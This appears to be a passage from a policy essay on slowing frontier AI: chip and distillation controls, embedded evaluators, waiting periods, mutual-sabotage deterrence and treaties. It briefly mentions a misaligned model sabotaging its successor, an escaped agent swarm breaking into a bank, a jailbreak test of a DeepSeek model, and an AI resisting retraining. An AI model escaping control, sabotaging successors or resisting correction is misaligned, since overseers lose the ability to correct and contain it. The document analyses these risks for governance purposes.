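Companies can take some steps against distillation on their own. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading AI company had gone that far. How well such a ban works depends on how well the company can identify its customers, and Anthropic says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It wants Congress to state clearly that this is illegal, and American labs to be able to share what they learn about such accounts with each other and the government. In the spring of 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice.

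Blocking Chinese labs from copying would give the leader more room to slow down, even though a follower that depends on copying also slows when the leader does. If half of the follower's progress is copied and it can't replace what it loses, a complete block would halve its pace. A leader that also moved at half pace could then keep its advantage indefinitely, instead of losing it after 24 months. In practice, some copying would continue, and Chinese researchers would replace some of the copied work with their own.

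The longer a slowdown lasts, the more likely it is that someone steals the leader's finished model, which would end the lead at once. If a foreign intelligence service has a 3 percent chance each month of stealing the leader's best model, it has a 22 percent chance of succeeding within eight months and 39 percent within 16. But a leader that has slowed down has a less capable model to steal, and the AI Futures Project counts this as a reason to spend more time at lower capability levels if security is poor.

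Better security makes every other part of the strategy more useful, but it gets less attention in Amodei's proposals than chips do. The outline for legislation would require companies to assess their security risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. An assessment could show that a lab's defences were too weak to stop a determined state, but fixing them would still cost money and inconvenience the lab.

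### Inspectors inside the companies

If several companies agree to slow down, each needs to know that the others are doing so. Amodei proposes giving nearly employee-level access to outside evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and the evaluators had started work by November.

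The nearest thing to an industry-wide rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. It should also make sure they do not hack into other systems.
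2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei has since written that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because an auditor who checks whether controls work has a narrower job than an evaluator who works among the engineers and can look at anything. None of the four layers limits how fast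 a company may improve its models.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

The speed limit in Amodei's outline is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company could not use it to improve future models, though it could use it for other work. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

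Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime.

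These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and the real delays could easily be shorter. The estimates also assume that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

The AI Futures Project has proposed stricter limits. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would then get new models before the companies could use them to build better ones, and a misaligned model would have no chance to sabotage its successor until later. Another would make companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving their models. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that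 tried to pass off ordinary development as safety work would be giving the results to its competitors.

Limits on compute are relatively easy to audit, because counting chips is easier than judging whether a model is safe enough. But they apply the same rule to every model, so they also slow down safer designs that a regulator would want to encourage. Officials using Amodei's blocking power could treat safe and unsafe models differently, but only if they could tell the two apart.

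### Whether a few months are enough

Lifland welcomes much of the plan but thinks it depends on far too short a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal. If that failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

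An example from the AI Futures Project starts from the same figures as Gan's model: 18 months at full speed to reach AI that outperforms top experts, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Good American regulation that kept the country ahead of China would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures, but if the remaining risk were that high, someone could support the plan and still find it frighteningly inadequate.

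Amodei is much more hopeful, and writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which no experiment has settled.

Even on Amodei's view, though, the present lead is too short. Gaining an extra year or two requires a lead of that length if the follower works alone, which is the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May. A shorter lead would give developers less time, but eight months would still be worth having. In the AI Futures Project's example, it would extend the most dangerous 18 months to 26, giving developers 44 percent more time to notice that something is going wrong.

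### Companies that profit from the plan

Anthropic stands to profit from chip controls, and it wants an industry-wide slowdown while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the winner of that competition decide how fast everyone should go.

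Investors did not seem to mind the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait. A single morning's trading can't show why, but investors may have decided that two weeks would cost the company almost nothing, or that a law based on its ideas would hurt its competitors more than Anthropic.

A better reason to distrust voluntary promises is that competitive pressure can undo them just when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed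 alone. This reasoning is sensible for a single company.

Parts of the plan do go against Anthropic's interests. The company loses Chinese-owned customers and lets outsiders look for embarrassing problems. Amodei also says that complying with a new federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. The right response to Karpf's objection is to have a public agency set the waiting period and choose the evaluators, so that Anthropic has less control over a plan it helped write.

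### Whether slowing down gives the lead away

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people have proposed would slow American developers by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. This is a good defence of testing and audits against the view of many American officials that any delay helps China. It doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown, which is meant to slow development by much more than 2 percent.

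If China did not slow down at all, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about four weeks, or between a tenth and a quarter of a lead of four to nine months. The 60-to-90-day wait could use up three and a half to five months, around half of a nine-month lead. If the lead is only four months, almost nothing would be left, and China might even move ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's plan therefore depends on the chip controls, and the longer wait is much riskier if the government keeps loosening them.

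Being overtaken would matter more if the new leader were careless. Anthropic cites a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of them, while American models complied with 8 percent. The test shows that the Chinese model was much easier to misuse, but it is weaker evidence about whether a Chinese lab would lose control of a superintelligence. American labs have also had failures of control, including the attack on Hugging Face.

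A leader could protect itself by deciding in advance to return to full speed if its rival came within, say, three months. It would need to know how close the rival was, taking into account the rival's unreleased models. A government that believed it was nine months ahead and wanted to keep three would use up six months of its lead. If its real lead was four months, China would be two months ahead by the end of the slowdown.

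## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that fears losing an AI race can threaten to sabotage its rival's programme instead of speeding up its own. The threat could slow both countries down if each could recognise a dangerous project in time, stop it, and convince the other that it would not be attacked if it held back. The United States and China could probably disrupt each other's largest data centres today, but they have not agreed on what would justify an attack, and each could easily misjudge how advanced the other's programme was.

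Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, set out the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Their wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

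### The reasons to attack and the steps of escalation

A government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to act first, the argument goes, because its survival is at risk whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. The rival's good intentions would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

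An attack would not have to begin with missiles. The proposal describes an escalation ladder, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage slows the training of its models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable parts of the project.
4. Physical attacks damage data centres or the infrastructure they depend on.
5. Wider hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

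Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. It also tells the attacker whether milder measures are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to keep sabotage from escalating. States should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and say which projects they consider threatening, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They should accept inspections and build their largest data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should not fortify these data centres in ways that a rival would see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

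In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A country that left its own most valuable project exposed to sabotage would be doing something similar.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, and to attack other targets if that fails |
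| When it must act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether it can see the trigger | Usually, because satellites and radar detect missiles | Only partly, because much of the evidence is in software and laboratories |
| Whether its ability to respond survives a first strike | Yes, on submarines and mobile launchers | Probably after sabotage, but perhaps not after the rival completes a superintelligence |
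| How reliably the response works | Some warheads would almost certainly get through | Nobody knows, and the project might recover |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation. They judge that four are missing from MAIM and three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM is a threat to pre-empt rather than retaliate. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

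Proponents of MAIM are right that it doesn't need everything that nuclear deterrence needs. A country whose data centres have been destroyed still has hackers and missiles, so a first attack would not usually prevent it from sabotaging its rival in return. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. The United States could attack Iran's nuclear programme without risking American cities, but it could not attack China's AI programme with the same confidence.

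A government that relies on sabotage also loses its chance to act if it waits too long. One with missile submarines can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened, because it will still be able to respond. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready for one.

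### Whether anyone would see the trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage over an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement in which people do none of the work. But today's AI-assisted research can turn into this gradually, so a foreign government would have to choose what share of the research models must be doing before it acts, such as 50, 90 or 100 percent. A developer could then stay just below that threshold.

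*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that full automation is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Setting an earlier threshold based on capabilities is hard, because training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know even less. Developers also often improve a model considerably after training.

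Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that vague threats can deter, but a state has no ordinary reason to black out another country, whereas developers improve their models every day and need to know which improvements would bring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, and propose regular talks to make the threat more precise.

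Governments can count chips and watch data centres from space, but they can't see a better algorithm that way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. American analysts might also mistake harmless activity for a dash for superintelligence, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service. More spying would reduce such mistakes, but the country being spied on can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its research or steal it.

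False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is secretly automating all its AI research, and that spies would detect such a project 90 percent of the time but would also raise the alarm over 10 percent of harmless programmes. An alarm would then be correct about 32 percent of the time (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)).

The time available matters as much as accuracy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, while some critics think it could take days or weeks. If spies needed six weeks to confirm what was happening and leaders needed another four to decide, they would have plenty of time if the recursion took a year, but too little if it took two months.

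### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The strongest part of the case for MAIM is that AI projects are physically vulnerable. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Many laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

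Disrupting a project is much easier than ending it, however. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, move work to other sites and rebuild. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This may overstate the difficulty for now, since an attacker could concentrate on the few sites with the most compute. The argument would be stronger if developers learned to train leading models across many small sites.

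*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that even on their own territory, American authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. A foreign attacker could ignore the legal obstacles but would still have to find the right computers.

MIRI also describes war games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects usually continued at a slower pace. A few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, but the result is plausible. If sabotage cut each project's speed by a fifth, a project that would have taken 20 months would take 25, and neither side would have a new reason to stop.

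RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a deeper problem. Sabotage would cost a country its AI project, but so would giving the project up voluntarily, so the country might as well try its luck. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which racing alone was worth 0.75 and joint restraint 0.5, shows what the threat must add. Let m be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and suppose that it leaves the racer with 0.5 − c, where c is the extra loss from being caught. Racing alone is then worth

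(1 − m) × 0.75 + m × (0.5 − c),

which is less than 0.5 only if m is greater than 0.25 / (0.25 + c). If c is zero, even sabotage that is almost certain to succeed will not deter. If c is 0.1, sabotage has to work more than 71 percent of the time, and if c is 0.5, more than 33 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that c would not be zero. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They also think the threat would be worthwhile even if it only pushed developers towards less dangerous methods. But the surest way to raise c is to threaten things other than the AI project. MIRI calls this a move from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the country suffer for trying. Punishment doesn't require sabotage to be as reliable, but it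 is much more likely to end in war.

### Striking too early or too late

Sabotaging a rival is worthwhile for a government if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm of the war it could start. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the rival is about to dominate, times the chance that sabotage would stop it, times the harm of domination. The expected harm of war is the chance that sabotage would start one, times the harm of that war.

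Suppose that a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of starting a war, and that war is twice as bad as domination. The government should attack only if it is more than 40 percent sure that the rival's project threatens domination. The alarm in the earlier example was correct 32 percent of the time, so it would not justify an attack. If the government thinks domination is as bad as war, because it expects permanent tyranny, the required confidence falls to 20 percent. It would then attack on the same alarm, even though the project is probably harmless. Fear of an autocratic victory makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

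Real officials can also trust a report too much. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN investigation into an incident that spring. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Inspectors could have examined the ship's cargo, but a false report about a secret AI project would be harder to disprove.

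Mutual suspicion would add to the pressure. If each side expected the other to attack once superintelligence seemed close, each might attack first. Mazarr quotes an earlier RAND essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Leaders could just as easily act too late. An official who proposed bombing data centres to stop AI training would face great resistance, because governments regard the training as normal business and the bombing as an act of war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough could take them by surprise. American leaders might also ignore Chinese threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

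Fear of retaliation could also stop an attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to show that vague threats work. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on AI projects, and MAIM would then fail because nobody would dare to carry it out.

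Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is true of the temptation to attack but less true of plans to attack, because a government that adopts sabotage as a policy prepares for it, and its rival prepares in return. Governments may prepare anyway, though. In August 2026, CNAS urged the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

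Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Lowering each estimate by ten points reduces the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39 percent. Even 39 percent is too low for a government to assume that mutual sabotage will arise and keep the peace by itself.

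### Using the threat to reach an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a first stage. Governments won't open their data centres to rivals without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage could provide one. Inspections would then let them agree on more precise limits, and inspectors could gradually replace spies. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for an American president to agree to limits too.

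MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but without inspections it can't tell which projects are dangerous. It could avoid this problem by threatening all of a rival's AI industry, or targets outside it, but few governments would accept blackmail on that scale.

A better approach is to base the threshold on things that states can already see. MIRI proposes moving it back to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. A government could notice a huge new data centre years before it could confirm what the models inside were doing. However, such limits would also hold back useful AI, so both countries would give up more. Another refinement, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, combines MAIM with earlier proposals for centralised international control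 of AI. Talks on thresholds could take place through the channel for discussing AI that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up in May 2026.

MAIM conflicts with the strategy of keeping a lead, which requires laboratories that no foreign state can break into. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM requires security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want the highest level of computer security, but few companies or governments would knowingly settle for less. If they did make cyber sabotage impossible, a frightened rival might have only physical attacks left, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

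Some RAND researchers would instead make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to pre-empt each other, and to disperse and protect their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. This approach makes most sense if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, because no single step would be worth a war. If one country could pull far ahead within months, its rival would find a dispersed and well-protected project much more frightening.

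### When the threat would slow the race

For the threat to reduce racing, both governments would need to meet several conditions at once.

- Each knows roughly which activities the other would attack, and can tell its own developers to avoid them.
- Each can detect those activities early enough to decide and act.
- Each can set a project back by much longer than it would take to rebuild, without attacking cities or nuclear forces.
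- Each believes that the other would carry out the threat, and also that it would not attack a country that held back.
- Leaders can speak to each other quickly when a data centre fails and nobody knows why.

The last two conditions are easy to neglect. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even when the victim can't identify the attacker. Anonymous sabotage can cause delay, but they also want early attacks to serve as warnings, and a warning is useless if the victim thinks its equipment broke down or blames the wrong country.

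The best evidence that the threat was working would be a government postponing a large training run after a warning, or admitting inspectors to avoid an attack. Slower progress alone would be weak evidence, because a shortage of chips could also cause it.

The Lowy Institute warns that when the winner takes everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. A threat of sabotage gives developers another reason to hurry, unless they expect the attack to come well before they could finish. Signs that the threat was speeding up the race would include governments moving AI research into secret or fortified sites, cutting safety tests to finish before an attack, or responding to sabotage with emergency funding.

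## Deciding what rivals could agree to

The United States and China can set up a hotline or share safety tests without trusting each other much, but neither step would stop an autocracy from winning the race. Only an agreement that kept either side from dominating could do that, and each side would have to give up far more for it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to any limits.

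### From a hotline to a halt

The least demanding agreement is an incident hotline. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company, as one did from OpenAI in July, and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could call Beijing, explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and help to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline makes accidental war less likely, but it barely reduces the fear that an autocracy will win the AI race, because the race continues.

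Under shared safety standards, developers in both countries would run the same tests before using a new model, for example to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. This would lower the risk that the winner of the race loses control of its AI, and neither country would fall behind by testing. But one country would still win, and it might be the autocracy.

Limits on the pace of AI development would delay any victory, but their effect on the balance of power depends on the rule the countries adopt. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries halve their pace, China will need 16 months to reach today's American level. By then the United States will have made another eight months' worth of progress, so its lead in capability will be as large as before. Such a rule protects a democratic lead but gives China little reason to sign. If the countries instead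 agree on a common ceiling at today's American level, China will catch up in eight months, and neither country will have to fear domination by the other for as long as the ceiling holds.

The rivals could also promise that whoever wins will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the gains. This directly addresses the fear of an autocratic winner, since the loser would keep its own government. But it is the hardest promise to believe, because nobody could force the winner to keep it.

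The most demanding agreement is a halt, under which nobody builds superintelligence. It gives the best protection against domination while it lasts, but it has to cover every country that could carry on alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before developers in another country caught up.

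### Why a certain share can beat a chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* why both countries might sign a promise to share, as long as they do it early. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning the race could exchange that chance for a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources. The two give the same share on average, but the guarantee is worth more to anyone who cares more about having enough than about having everything. Superintelligence could also make the world so rich that a fifth of its future wealth would be far more than any country has today.

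To see how much room there is for a bargain, suppose each country values a share at the square root of its size, so that everything is worth 1 and a fifth is worth about 0.45. The weaker country's 20 percent chance of winning everything is worth only 0.2, so it should accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The stronger country's 80 percent chance is worth 0.8, so it should accept any guaranteed share above 64 percent. Both are better off with any deal that gives the weaker country between 4 and 36 percent.

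| Weaker country's chance of winning | Smallest share it should accept | Largest share the stronger country should offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

So the opportunity shrinks well before anyone has built superintelligence. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win, because China would have little left to bargain with. An American official might reply that waiting is attractive because China would then settle for less. Waiting is reasonable for a leader who is sure the lead will grow and nothing will go badly wrong in the meantime.

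The formula suits wealth better than military power. A second trillion dollars matters less than the first, but a government might care most about the last tenth of military power, because gaining it would remove its last rival. A regime that feels threatened by the mere existence of free countries might rather gamble than accept any division. Rivals will therefore find it easier to agree on sharing wealth than on sharing the means to fight.

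### Making the winner keep its promise

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. The loser knows this in advance, so the promise to share may be worth little. Suppose the weaker country gives up its attempt in return for a 20 percent share, and gets nothing if the winner breaks the promise. By the same formula, it should accept only if it is at least 45 percent sure that the winner will keep its word.

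Russia made a promise of this kind in 1994, when it agreed to respect Ukraine's borders and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, long after Ukraine had lost any chance of a nuclear deterrent.

The most reliable remedy is to prevent either country from getting far enough ahead to break its promise safely. If both always have similar AI, each can punish the other for breaking it. A common ceiling on capabilities could keep their AI similar, so a promise to share is much more believable when combined with limits on pace.

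The leader could also share the benefits in advance, for example by letting other countries run the best models in their own data centres. Those countries would then depend less on the winner's later generosity. The winner might still seize or disable the models, but it would have to attack openly.

Countries could also build the promise into the AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that treaties would be easier to make if each country knew how the other's AI would behave in almost any situation and could check that its developers had trained it that way. An American military AI might then refuse to plan the conquest of China, and a Chinese one the conquest of Taiwan. But the winner could train a replacement without the restriction. An AI could prevent this only by resisting its owners' attempts to change it, which is one of the behaviours safety researchers most want to avoid.

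AI might help rival governments reach a deal. Negotiations often fail because each side would have to reveal a secret to show that an offer was fair. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that could compare both sides' secrets, report only the terms the delegates agreed on, and erase the rest. Both governments would first have to trust the delegates.

### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

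Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, have written the most detailed legal text for a halt. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers, and all its members would have to consent to every new decision. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day. In an emergency its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each government could therefore be sure that the other would not rewrite the treaty against its wishes, but either could also block a change the treaty badly needed.

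Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows which step would produce such a system, the ban also covers training runs above a set amount of computation. People could keep using today's models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

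The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that limits on computation would fail without this ban. Each year, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third. After five years at that rate, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need about four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years' worth of progress.

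To enforce the agreement, members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. They would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt the offending project by other means. This last resort resembles MAIM, but a government would know much better which activities might bring an attack, because the treaty would list them.

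The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. Most people would still call the treaty a success, but Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure.

Governments could accept these terms in stages. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grew. The halt might last for decades, and one condition for ending it could be that researchers had been solving alignment problems successfully for several years. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

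### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead. It would also sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Losing the lead is the most serious drawback for anyone who wants a democracy to stay ahead in case the treaty fails.

They also admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, because governments would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence with very little public oversight.

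This is a good answer to the fear of world domination, but it does less for people who already live under an autocracy. Chinese police could keep using existing models to watch citizens, and the treaty would give their government a respectable reason to watch its scientists more closely. Scher and colleagues propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, which courts could enforce in a democracy but probably not in China.

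The treaty could also fail slowly. Scher and colleagues expect that American leaders might come to suspect a secret Chinese project and have to choose between tolerating it and leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Fear of an autocratic winner would push them towards leaving, even on weak evidence.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slowdown in AI development rather than a halt. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but the group says it would have arrived in 2030 without a deal.

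Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how it would work.

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and find nearly all the existing ones.
2. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can audit.
3. Companies go on improving their models under a common ceiling, which the two governments raise together. Other countries follow the same rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.
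4. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts. These systems work on alignment under heavy guard until people trust the results enough to go further.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, explained its principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish full records of how they trained their models, while customers' use of the models would stay private. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had given a model a hidden loyalty, and companies in many countries could catch up. Plan A addresses the fear of an autocratic winner by ensuring that no government or company has the best AI to itself.

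The plan deliberately avoids waiting too long. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A slowdown that achieved nothing for 50 years would probably collapse and leave everyone where they started.

Each country would give its rival the means to destroy its computing power, so that cheating becomes unattractive. In the version Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips also shut down unless the rival keeps sending them permission to run. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the cheater's data centres. This answers the commitment problem because each country can take away the other's computing power.

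### If the deal collapses

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A would make a later race much faster. The plan holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would take a year now would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast), so a rival that cheated might finish before anyone had decided how to respond.

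Davidson also doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, a country would not punish a cheat for fear of losing its own data centres in retaliation. By then the targets would also have to include chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy. A president would be under enormous pressure to do nothing.

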